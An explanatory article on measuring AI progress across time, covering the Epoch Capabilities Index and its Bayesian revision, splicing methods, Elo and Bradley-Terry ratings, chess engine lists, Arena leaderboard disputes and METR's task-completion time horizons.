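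Epoch originally used the single set of values that best fitted the scores. On November 4, 2026, it switched to a Bayesian method, which produces thousands of plausible sets. According to Álvarez and Barry (2026) in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Epoch switched because the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and lets users compare models directly. Each set contains a capability for every model, so users can count how often model A has a higher capability than model B. Comparing the two models' error bars is less reliable, because an error in estimating a benchmark that both models took can shift both capability estimates in the same direction.

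A Bayesian fit starts with assumptions, called priors, about which values are plausible. Epoch's priors for capabilities and difficulties are so wide that they have little effect. The slopes share a common prior, whose spread the fit estimates from the data, so a new benchmark with few scores gets a slope close to that of a typical benchmark until more results arrive. The method uses no information about release dates, developers or computing power, so an upward trend in the index can't come from an assumption that newer models are better.

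Each benchmark also has its own noise level, s, and the expected spread of scores around a prediction μ is

standard deviation = 2s × √(μ(1 − μ))

If s is 10 points, the standard deviation is 10 points at a predicted score of 50 percent, 6 points at 90 percent and 2 points at 99 percent. For each model, Epoch reports the average of the plausible capabilities and the range that contains the middle 90 percent of them.

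The curve that describes the noise can't handle scores of exactly 0 or 100 percent, so Epoch changes these to 0.1 and 99.9. Two weeks after the switch, Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice. They do so because the curve uses the logarithm of a score's distance from 100 percent, which is −6.9 for a score of 99.9 and −9.2 for 99.99. The closer the cutoff is to 100, the more a perfect score raises a model's estimate, even though the model's answers are the same. This should mostly affect models that have saturated several benchmarks, which are often frontier models.

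### What the Rosetta Stone paper found

The index grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which also funded it. The study fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It used ordinary least squares with a small penalty on large values, and set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

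The rankings looked plausible. GPT-5 came first with 2.65, followed by o3 and Grok 4 with 2.51, while GPT-4 had 1.60 and Claude 2.0 had 1.40. FrontierMath's Tier 4 was among the hardest benchmarks. Agreement with what users already believed is only weak support for the estimates, but the researchers also compared predicted and actual scores. The predictions explained an average of 81 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71 percent on those with more than 25.

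Ho and colleagues are less confident in their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks and think these estimates are probably too high. Most models had scored near zero on these benchmarks, which shows that the benchmarks are hard but gives little idea of how hard.

From 2023 to late 2025, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The ten best models were within 0.2 units of each other, or a little over four months of progress at that rate. The researchers then changed one part of the analysis at a time:

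| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Dropping a random share of the benchmarks, 100 times | Median of 0.54 units a year, with 95 percent of results between 0.43 and 0.64 |
| Adding models from before 2023 | 0.42 units a year |
| Using a different benchmark to set the scale | Very small changes in capabilities |
| Including models with fewer scores | Similar capabilities, but more outliers |
| Replacing the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent | Almost the same accuracy |

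The results depended more on which years the researchers included than on which benchmarks. A slower trend over the longer period could mean that progress sped up or, as the researchers warn, that the few scores from the early years are unreliable. With the early data included, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 1.0, although many people had found the later step less impressive. The researchers suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel smaller, or that the estimates for the oldest models are wrong.

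They also used the scale to estimate how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability. Their central estimate was a sixfold reduction each year, but the estimates ranged from almost no reduction to a fiftyfold one, depending mainly on which family of Llama models they used to measure the effect of computing power.

### Old scores change when new data arrive

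Estimates from a joint fit can change whenever data are added. When X joined the example of U, V and W, the gap between U and W changed from 2.35 to either 2.55 or 1.81, even though neither model had taken another test. Epoch AI warns that ECI values may shift slightly for models whose own data have not changed, and that it may revisit the two anchors. At launch, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* described the plan to keep them as rough.

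Comparing scores from different announcements is therefore risky. Epoch reported a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to *Alexander Barry*, Epoch AI's page on the researcher's work. Fable 5.2's score of 174 dates from November, a week after the switch to Bayesian estimation. The eight-point gap includes both the difference between the models and any effect of the new method and data. To compare the models, a researcher should take both scores from the same edition of the index.

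The same difficulty is more serious for price statisticians, because pensions, wages and rents often follow a consumer price index, and nobody wants to recalculate them every month. Statisticians therefore often treat the first release as final. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does this with its main index, but revises its separate chained index over roughly the following year.

Statisticians keep published results from a multilateral method fixed by combining a rolling window with splicing. They fit the method only to recent data, such as the last 13 or 25 months. Each month they move the window forward, refit the method and splice only the newest month's result onto the published series. Ivancic, Diewert and Fox proposed this for GEKS with a 13-month window, the shortest that includes the same month in two years.

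There are several ways to attach the newest result. Suppose the publisher of a capability index has frozen the scores of E, F and G, and then fits everything again when H appears:

| Model | Published score | New fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 140 | 140 |
| F | 150 | 152 |
| G | 155 | 158 |
| H | – | 163 |

- A movement splice uses the most recent step. H is 5 points above G in the new fit, so its published score is 155 + 5 = 160.
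- A window splice goes back to the oldest model in the window. H is 23 points above E, so its score is 140 + 23 = 163.
- A mean splice averages over all the models that appear in both fits. They give 163, 161 and 160, so H gets 161.3.

Errors can accumulate over a series of splices. With the movement splice, H's published score is 3 points too low because G's frozen score is now 3 points too low. If every later fit also raised the previous newcomer by 3 points, the published series would be 12 points too low after four releases. A window splice relies on an older model whose estimate has had time to settle, and a mean splice relies on several models, but both can still carry errors from one window to the next. Longer windows reduce this accumulation because they need fewer independent links to cover the same period.

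The drift could easily go the other way for AI. If new benchmarks at first seem harder than they are, as Ho and colleagues suspect, a new model that does well on them may receive too high a score. A joint fit can correct this when more results come in, while a frozen series would keep the error and pass it on to later models.

No contract depends on a capability index the way pensions depend on the price index, so there is little reason to accept drift in return for stability. It is better to revise everything and keep a dated copy, or vintage, of each edition. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps such an archive for economic statistics, which lets researchers see what forecasters knew at the time. With vintages of a capability index, anyone could reproduce an old claim about progress and check how much of it still holds after later revisions. A useful archive would contain the benchmark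 scores and code as well as the index.

### Sparse and selected scores

The paper's data covered only about a fifth of the possible combinations of models and benchmarks. Sparse data can still be enough, since the regression could compare U and W without a shared benchmark. But if no score links two groups of models and benchmarks, the fit can move one whole group up or down without changing any prediction. If only one model links them, anything unusual about that model affects the estimated distance between the groups.

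Anthropic's internal version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, which Anthropic joined to Epoch's public data. The overlap is too sparse to compare its scores directly with the public ones, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of what the company published about Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for that model, which made its score more uncertain.

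Epoch's main safeguard is to include a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 percent, where scores are most informative. The Bayesian ranges also widen when data are scarce, but they assume the formula is right, and they can't show that an important connecting model was tuned for one of the benchmarks.

Missing scores are a bigger concern when someone chooses which ones to leave out. Suppose a developer runs a model on eight benchmarks, and its results vary around its general level by 0.3 logits. If the developer publishes only the best four, their average will be 0.22 logits too high. On benchmarks with a slope of 0.1, this adds about 2 points to the model's ECI. Epoch replies that its own tests and independent leaderboards include unflattering results too, which should dilute the effect. The 14 benchmarks with developer-reported scores matter most for older models.

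Developers can also train for particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing 9 benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had published a result with 10 on which none had. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the published group, equal to two or three months of progress, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences almost as large. The test is too weak to rule out an effect of that size, and a published result is a crude sign that a developer trained for the benchmark. Epoch says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimize more aggressively for benchmarks, which would make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is.

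### More than one kind of capability

A single number cannot show that a model is good at code and poor at images. In the paper, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software engineering, and worse on GeoBench, where models work out where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham that found two main dimensions in much the same data. The first was general capability, and the second, which Burnham called "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

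Epoch now publishes separate indexes for some fields. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software index. Their order on the general index therefore depends on how many coding benchmarks it includes. Nobody sets each benchmark's weight by hand, but choosing which benchmarks to include has a similar effect. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two equally hard halves would roughly double its influence without changing the questions.

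The best argument for a single number is that it predicts most scores well, because newer models have tended to improve at nearly everything. Differences of 2 or 3 points between profiles are small compared with the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The index is therefore more reliable for measuring progress over several years than for ranking the current top models. It could become less reliable for measuring long-term progress if the mix of benchmarks shifts steadily towards the skills that are improving fastest. A statistical model with several capabilities per AI model would help detect such a shift, but it would have to estimate many more values from the same incomplete table of scores.

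### Whether the distances come from the data

The most fundamental objection is about the size of the steps. Epoch describes the scale as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that these equal steps come from the S-curve, not from the benchmark scores. On the S-curve, going from 50 to 73 percent is about the same gain in capability as going from 88 to 95 percent. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line, which fitted the data equally well, and on that line the first gain is more than three times as large as the second.

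Simple algebra shows how far this problem goes. Suppose the best models of three successive years have ECI scores of 130, 140 and 150, which looks like steady progress. Replace each capability and difficulty with a new value, 2^((ECI − 130)/10). The three models now have capabilities of 1, 2 and 4, which looks like exponential growth. If c and d are the new capability and difficulty, the original formula becomes

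score = cᵏ / (cᵏ + dᵏ)

where k is the benchmark's slope multiplied by 14.4. This formula is about as simple as the original and predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. No amount of benchmark data could show which of the two scales is the right one.

The essay concedes that the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad picture, since the index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' rank order. The more serious concern is that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. If progress slowed and each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, scores would keep climbing as before. The fitted slope can reveal the narrower range only if every benchmark follows an S-curve of the same shape. If the shapes can differ, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

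One reply is that a point on the index has a practical meaning. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, ten more points multiply a model's odds of success by 2.7, wherever it starts on the scale. Researchers can check this prediction against real scores, and it holds fairly well for most benchmarks with plenty of data. The relation between the index and the scores is a fact about the models and the tests, even though the choice of logits as the unit is a convention.

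That reply supports statements about benchmark performance, but the objection still applies to statements about capability in general. Epoch AI notes that other quantities need not be linear in ECI. When it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. Epoch AI puts the recent trend at 14 points a year. If that relationship held, this linear growth in ECI would correspond to exponential growth in the time horizon, which would become about seven times as long each year.

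Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random, but the remaining ones come from the same designers and are fitted with the same S-curve, so this test can't show whether the results depend on either. It would be more informative to fit the index with several different curves and to score each model only on benchmarks that existed before its release. Conclusions that hold in all of these versions, such as which of two models is stronger, don't depend on the choice of scale.

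## Ratings from head-to-head comparisons

Some evaluations rate models by how often they beat each other, with a person, a judge model or the rules of a game determining the winner. These comparisons need no answer key and don't saturate as long as strong opponents are available, but a model's rating can change when its opponents change.

### The Elo and Bradley-Terry formulas

Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn the difference between two ratings into an expected score:

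expected score of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A draw counts as half a win. Equal ratings give an expected score of 50 percent, a lead of 100 points gives 64 percent, and a lead of 400 gives 91 percent. The rating difference is the log-odds of the expected score, scaled so that 174 points equal one logit.

After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score and K controls the size of the change. If K is 32 and two players have equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. Because E is calculated from the players' ratings before each game, the final ratings depend partly on the order of the games.

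The Bradley-Terry model avoids this by fitting all the results at once. It gives each player a positive strength π, and the probability that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

Setting R = 400 × log₁₀(π) turns this into the Elo formula. It also closely resembles item response theory, with the opponent's strength in place of the benchmark's difficulty.

Here too, the results determine only the differences between ratings, so the publisher has to set the level by fixing either one model's rating or the average. If the publisher fixes one model at 1000 and a serving fault cuts its win rate against equally strong models from 50 to 45 percent, those models' ratings rise by 35 points. Switching to a different anchor moves every rating by the same amount if both anchors' ratings come from the same fit.

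A fixed average has a different problem, because newcomers change it. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, treats each benchmark as a series of contests in which the model with the higher score wins, then rescales the ratings to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Suppose three models have ratings of 1400, 1500 and 1600 before rescaling, and a fourth joins them at 1800:

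| Rating before rescaling | Score with three models | Score with four models |
|---|---|---|
| 1400 | 37.8 | 38.2 |
| 1500 | 50.0 | 44.9 |
| 1600 | 62.2 | 51.7 |
| 1800 | – | 65.2 |

The former leader drops by more than ten points without losing any game it used to win. In Hudson's pool of 288 models, a new model has much less effect, and established models typically move by less than 2 points between runs. Even so, Hudson warns against comparing scores from runs before and after major additions of data.

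### Win rates against one opponent

The simplest contest uses a single fixed opponent and reports each model's win rate against it. This works well while the opponent is about as strong as the models. Once the models win almost every time, the same gain in win rate represents a much larger difference in rating. A rise from 50 to 53 percent corresponds to 21 rating points, while a rise from 95 to 98 percent corresponds to 165.

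The uncertainty also grows as the win rate rises above 50 percent. With 500 comparisons, a rating has a standard error of 16 points at a win rate of 50 percent, 36 at 95 percent and 55 at 98 percent. The 165-point gap between two models that win 95 and 98 percent of their comparisons therefore has a standard error of 66 points.

Mistakes by the judge make this worse. If the judge picks the wrong winner in 2 percent of comparisons, a model that should win 95 percent of them will win 93.2 percent, and one that should win 99 percent will win 97.0 percent. The measured gap between the two models is then 152 points instead of 287, and more comparisons won't correct it. Evaluators eventually have to choose a stronger opponent and link the new win rates to the old ones.

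### Why wins don't always add up

Suppose A beats B in 60 percent of games and B beats C in 60 percent. Each result implies a gap of about 70 points, so adding the two gaps puts A 141 points above C, which corresponds to A beating C 69 percent of the time. If A actually wins only 64 percent of their games, the direct comparison implies a gap of 100 points. The chained estimate is then 41 points too high, even if every win rate is exact.

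A Bradley-Terry fit to all three match-ups, with equal numbers of games, gives a gap of 114 points, which is a compromise between the two estimates. No set of ratings would match all three win rates. If C had been retired before A arrived, the two would never have played each other, and the fit would give 141.

Results can even be circular. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60 percent of the time, the fitted model gives all three the same rating and predicts that each wins half its games. Adding up the rating gaps implied by these results would put A 211 points above itself. This can happen when players have different strengths and weaknesses, which a single number can't describe.

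### Chess engines

Computer chess has the longest record of this kind of rating. Volunteers run thousands of games between chess programs, called engines, and publish the results as rating lists. When one older list replaced its test computers, its maintainers ran games between the old and new machines to keep the ratings comparable.

Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, reports results from several lists by the same group of testers. Two of them use different sets of shuffled starting positions:

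| Engine | Fischer Random list | Chess324 list |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless 0.9.0 | 4101 | 3822 |
| Stockfish 18 | 4093 | 3829 |
| Berserk 14 | 4040 | 3764 |
| Dragon 3.3 | 3998 | 3734 |

Stockfish 18 is rated 264 points lower on the Chess324 list, which one of the testers had restarted from scratch, than on the other list. But its lead over Dragon 3.3 is 95 points on both, so the lists differ much more in the level of their ratings than in the gaps between engines.

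A large pool also keeps old ratings fairly stable. The engine Torch v4 had 4090 points on the Fischer Random list in *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (13th December)* (2025) and 4081 in September 2026. Torch fell from first place to third as new versions of its rivals joined, but the change in its rating is within the margins of error.

The developers of Stockfish, a free engine that is far stronger than any human, test each release against an earlier one. They reported gains of up to 50 points for Stockfish 16 over version 15, up to 46 for Stockfish 17 over version 16, and up to 46 for Stockfish 18 over version 17. Chained together, these make 142 points. The independent Computer Chess Index (2026) has ratings for the same versions at three speeds:

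| Step | Developers' tests | Index, 8-second games | Index, 1-minute games | Index, 2.4-minute games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 16 | up to 50 | 54 | 2 | 22 |
| 16 to 17 | up to 46 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| 17 to 18 | up to 46 | 31 | 10 | 27 |
| 15 to 18 | up to 142 | 92 | 22 | 66 |

(The times are each player's starting allowance, and players also get a little extra for every move.)

The index shows between 15 and 65 percent of the chained gain. Chaining may explain part of the gap, since a new version can learn to exploit weaknesses that its predecessor has but other engines don't. For this reason, chess programmers generally expect tests between versions of one engine to exaggerate progress. The *Leela Chess Zero Rating List (CCRL Estimate)* was set up partly to catch changes in performance that the engine's self-play ratings don't show.

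However, the test conditions differ too. "Up to" presumably means the best of several results. Stockfish's developers start their games from lopsided positions, because the best engines mostly draw from balanced ones, and draws shrink rating gaps. An engine that wins 8 games, loses 2 and draws 90 scores 53 percent, a lead of 21 points. If it wins 40, loses 10 and draws 50, it still wins four games for every loss, but it scores 65 percent and leads by 108 points. A direct match between versions 15 and 18 under the developers' conditions would show how much of the gap comes from chaining.

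Thinking time matters as much as the choice of opponent. The index shows a gain of 521 points from Stockfish 8 in 2016 to Stockfish 18 in 8-second games, but only 348 in one-minute games. The effort setting could similarly affect measured progress for language models.

NCM, an independent tester, avoids chaining by using a fixed opponent. Its *Dev Builds » 20251101-1036* (2025) describes playing every development version of Stockfish 20,000 times against Stockfish 14, enough games to bring the standard error below 2.5 points when the two are closely matched. NCM has since switched the opponent to Stockfish 15, so a continuous series requires games between Stockfish 14 and Stockfish 15, or development versions that played both.

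### How arena ratings move

The best-known ratings of language models come from Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena started in 2023 by computing Elo ratings from these votes and later switched to the Bradley-Terry model.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) shows how often the conditions change. New models have few votes, and retired models can't collect any more. Since July 2025, Arena has therefore given less weight to kinds of battles that appear more often. It still includes votes on retired models in the fit because they help estimate the ratings of those models' opponents.

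The rules on who can vote have also changed. In the video arena, members of a Discord community could previously vote on videos made from other people's prompts. By March 2026, only the person who wrote the prompt could vote.

In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from ordinary single-model chats, 10 percent of which it had already been turning into battles between two randomly chosen models. These battles tend to have longer and harder prompts and more coding, so they favour models that are good at such work. Arena also found that users favoured the model on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the earlier answers in the chat. It added a term for each bias to the regression to estimate its effect and remove it from the ratings. Arena also planned to add older votes of this kind, and warned that scores would shift slightly.

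Sometimes only one model's rating changes. In July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards from votes cast on or after July 1. A researcher who had saved the earlier scores would see a change that might be unrelated to the other models or the prompts.

Even when the rules stay the same, users gradually ask for different things. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 percent in April 2023 to 43.5 percent in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian would have gained from this shift without improving, provided it was still being compared with others.

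### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Singh and colleagues combined records of about two million battles and examined 243 public models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They found that Arena had, without announcing it, stopped or nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to users. Arena's official list of retired models had 47 entries. Retirement affected 80 percent of proprietary models and nearly 90 percent of open ones.

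A simulation shows how retiring a model can distort rankings when prompts change. It compared four models in 2,000 battles, mostly on one task in the first half and mostly on another in the second. Model B beat model D 90 percent of the time on the first task but only 20 percent on the second. B would be rated 382 points above D on the first task alone, but only 35 points above it on an even mix of both. When D was retired halfway through, A and D ended up too low in the ranking and B and C too high.

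In another simulation, seven models played 2,000 battles. The fit recovered their true order when any two models could meet, but misplaced four of them when each could meet only a few of the others. As with benchmark scores, the data can't determine how far apart two groups of models are if nothing connects them. With battles, the same problem arises if one group wins every battle against the other.

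Both simulations show what can go wrong, but they don't measure the error in the real leaderboard. Arena has far more votes than the simulations and still counts votes on retired models, so its models seem unlikely to split into completely separate groups. Changing prompts are harder to dismiss as a source of error, because old votes can't show how a retired model would have handled new requests.

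Singh and colleagues also found that models were sampled very unequally. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34 percent of battles, while the maximum for the startup Reka was 3.3 percent. In a Bradley-Terry fit, this mainly makes some ratings more precise than others. With ten times as many votes, the standard error is about a third as large. But companies also see the prompts sent to their models and can train on them.

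The most disputed finding is about private tests. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 anonymous variants on Arena's main leaderboard. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best one benefits from luck as well as any real differences between them. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report that this raised the published score by about 100 points in simulations with ten variants. In another, they report an increase of about 50 points with twenty.

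LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It estimates that 50 tests with 3,000 votes raise a score by about 11 points, and that this gain disappears as new votes come in. Luck alone would produce a similar gain. After 3,000 votes in even contests, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-rated of 50 identical models would on average be rated about 14 points too high.

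For choosing the best of ten variants to add 100 points, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 65. That would require large differences between the models themselves, and new votes would not remove the resulting advantage. LMArena considers this legitimate because the company has found a better model. It still complicates measuring progress, because a company that tests 27 variants tends to get a higher rating from the same general ability than one that submits a single model, and the chosen variant may be better only at pleasing Arena's voters.

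Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard with two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were around 20 points, so the difference is consistent with chance, as LMArena points out. But a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from such chance differences. Two different variants of a larger model were further apart, scoring 1059 and 1097.

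The operators also said they show the best models more often, whoever made them, because users prefer this. They denied giving large companies special treatment and said any company could test as many variants as Arena had room for.

Private testing can also make it unclear which model a rating belongs to. According to Willison (2025), Arena said in April 2025 that the Llama 4 Maverick on its leaderboard was a version customized for human preference. Arena then added the public version separately.

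### Arena's current rules

Arena has since adopted some of the proposed reforms. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a public list now records every model retired from battles. Arena may retire a model if it is no longer publicly accessible, if a newer one in the same series exists, or if several companies offer better models for less money.

Public models typically have equal chances of appearing in a battle, with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". The April version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), listed extra battles for new or leading models as an example, but the current version omits it.

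Companies may still test several private variants and withdraw them, although Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three variants at a time. If a model's votes were cast before its release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that wants a score on the leaderboard before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release.

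Arena says that its weighting keeps the scores unbiased no matter how often it shows each model. This holds if a single rating per model describes all the results. If model A beats model C less often than their ratings predict, the weights can change how much that result counts, but only if the two models have been compared directly. Researchers measuring progress over several years would therefore learn more if Arena kept a few old open-weight models in regular battles.

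### Automatic contests that replaced their baseline and judge

Human votes are slow to collect, so researchers also built contests with a fixed set of prompts, a fixed opponent and a language model as the judge. AlpacaEval, released in 2023, had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Leading models soon won nearly every comparison, and version 2 used GPT-4 Turbo as both the opponent and the judge.

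Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, also changed its opponent and judge. It began in 2024 with a March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 as the opponent and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. In 2025, its second version used o3-mini as the opponent on the hard prompts, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges.

If only the opponent changes, a match between the old and new opponents makes win rates against them comparable. Suppose a model beat the old opponent 90 percent of the time, which puts it 382 Elo points ahead, and the new opponent beat the old one 85 percent of the time, which puts it 301 points ahead. The model should then beat the new opponent about 61 percent of the time. If the judge changes too, the new judge has to regrade the old answers before the win rates can be compared.

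A fixed set of prompts also makes it easier to train for the test. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on data mixes in which 0, 30 or 70 percent came from Arena battles. On Arena-Hard, the win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5 percent with no Arena data to 49.9 percent with the 70 percent mix, a gain of about 200 rating points. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 66.5 to 65.9 percent. Training on similar prompts can therefore raise a win rate this much without improving general knowledge. LMArena objects that Arena-Hard has no human voters, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the real leaderboard.

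More recent contests, such as AA-Briefcase, often use a pool of opponents and several judges. In June 2026, Arena added a leaderboard for agents that uses both votes and signs of success or trouble in users' sessions. Arena has already redefined two of these measures. One used to count how many turns a model needed to recover from a failed command, so a model that never failed got no credit. Since October, a language model has judged every command, and the score depends on how often commands fail. Arena reported that many models shifted, and promised to publish older scores recalculated under the new definition, which would let researchers compare both definitions on the same sessions.

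## Human working time as the unit of measurement

A model's Elo rating depends on its opponents, and its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index can change when results for other models arrive. Human working time avoids both problems. If a skilled programmer needs four hours to fix a bug, later AI releases don't change that. The evaluation group METR has measured progress this way since March 2025. Its main measure is the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long humans need for tasks that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing.

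Hours also mean something to people who have never seen a benchmark, but they are easy to misread. A four-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for four hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From success rates to a time horizon

Version 1.1 of METR's task suite contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes longer than 30 hours. For most tasks, METR hired skilled professionals, called baseliners, to do the task as quickly as they could, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. Baseliners have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR uses the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts as the length of the task.

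Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits the curve

p = σ(b × [ln h − ln t])

where p is the probability that the model completes a task of length t, and σ turns a logit into a probability. The fit estimates h and b for each model. If t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50 percent, so h is the 50 percent horizon. The slope b describes how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. At 80 percent the odds of success are 4 to 1, so solving the equation for t gives

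80 percent horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/b)

If h is 12 hours, the 80 percent horizon is 3 hours when b is 1 and about 1 hour 10 minutes when b is 0.6, roughly the value that METR's results imply for Claude Opus 4.6.

The formula is a form of item response theory in which people's working times set the difficulty of the tasks. METR can therefore fit each model separately, and adding or retiring one model does not change another's horizon. To estimate the trend, METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons by release date, and the slope gives the doubling time. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four different trends to the version 1.1 data about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly.

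A 50 percent horizon describes an average across tasks, and a model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running a model more times on the same tasks therefore adds little information, and measuring the horizon more precisely requires more tasks.

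### How revisions moved the results

METR replaced version 1.0 of the suite with version 1.1 in January 2026, adding longer tasks, removing flawed ones and changing the software that runs the tests. Claude Opus 4.5's measured horizon rose 11 percent, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, which raises yearly growth in horizons from a factor of 4.6 to 6.9.

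The small change for Opus 4.5 can't explain the much steeper trend. Over a thousand days, a doubling time of 165 days multiplies the horizon by 67, while one of 131 days multiplies it by 199, about three times as much. The new version must have lowered the estimates for older models, raised those for other recent models, or changed the set of models in the fit. Comparing only the latest model's score before and after a revision can therefore miss most of the revision's effect on the trend.

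In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the fit. The software had penalised large values of b, a common technique called regularisation, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. The correction reduced recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent and had less effect on those of earlier models.

Strong models were more affected because they succeed on most of the suite, so estimating their horizons requires extending the curve to longer tasks, which are rare or missing. Suppose a model solves 90 percent of one-hour tasks and nobody has tested it on longer ones. The curve falls to 50 percent at 9 hours if the slope is 1, but at 11.5 hours if the slope is 0.9. A 10 percent error in the slope therefore changes the horizon by more than a quarter.

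The same sensitivity means that a model's horizon can fall when its results improve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower. Removing them made it steeper, so it reached 50 percent at a shorter task length.

The choice of tasks matters at least as much. About 15 percent of the suite is public, so a model could have seen those tasks in training. Leaving out these public tasks changed most models' 50 percent horizons by no more than 5 to 10 percent, but cut Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks, including one that Opus 4.6 completed every time after Opus 4.5 had failed every attempt.

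Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the research tasks. The research tasks mainly involve optimisation, which this model is unusually good at. METR therefore thinks that the scores are probably legitimate and that the drop shows how strongly a handful of tasks can affect a single horizon estimate.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 percent horizon |
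|---|---|
| All tasks, after the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 h |
| All tasks, adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The published margin of error is wide enough to cover all of these. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.5 on version 1.0, METR (2026) reported an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. These intervals account for uncertainty from the selection of tasks in the suite, but not for errors in the human times.

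A large error in one model's horizon matters less for the trend. If horizons double every 131 days, the 40 percent drop for Opus 4.6 is equivalent to about three months of progress. That error is serious when comparing two models released a few months apart, but small in a six-year trend.

### Adding longer tasks

By May 2026, the leading models were too strong for version 1.1 of the suite, which needed longer tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that the suite's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

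METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Because the tasks have changed too, a doubling time based partly on the new ones can't be compared directly with the earlier 131 days to show acceleration. Epoch AI has, however, found acceleration in three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics.

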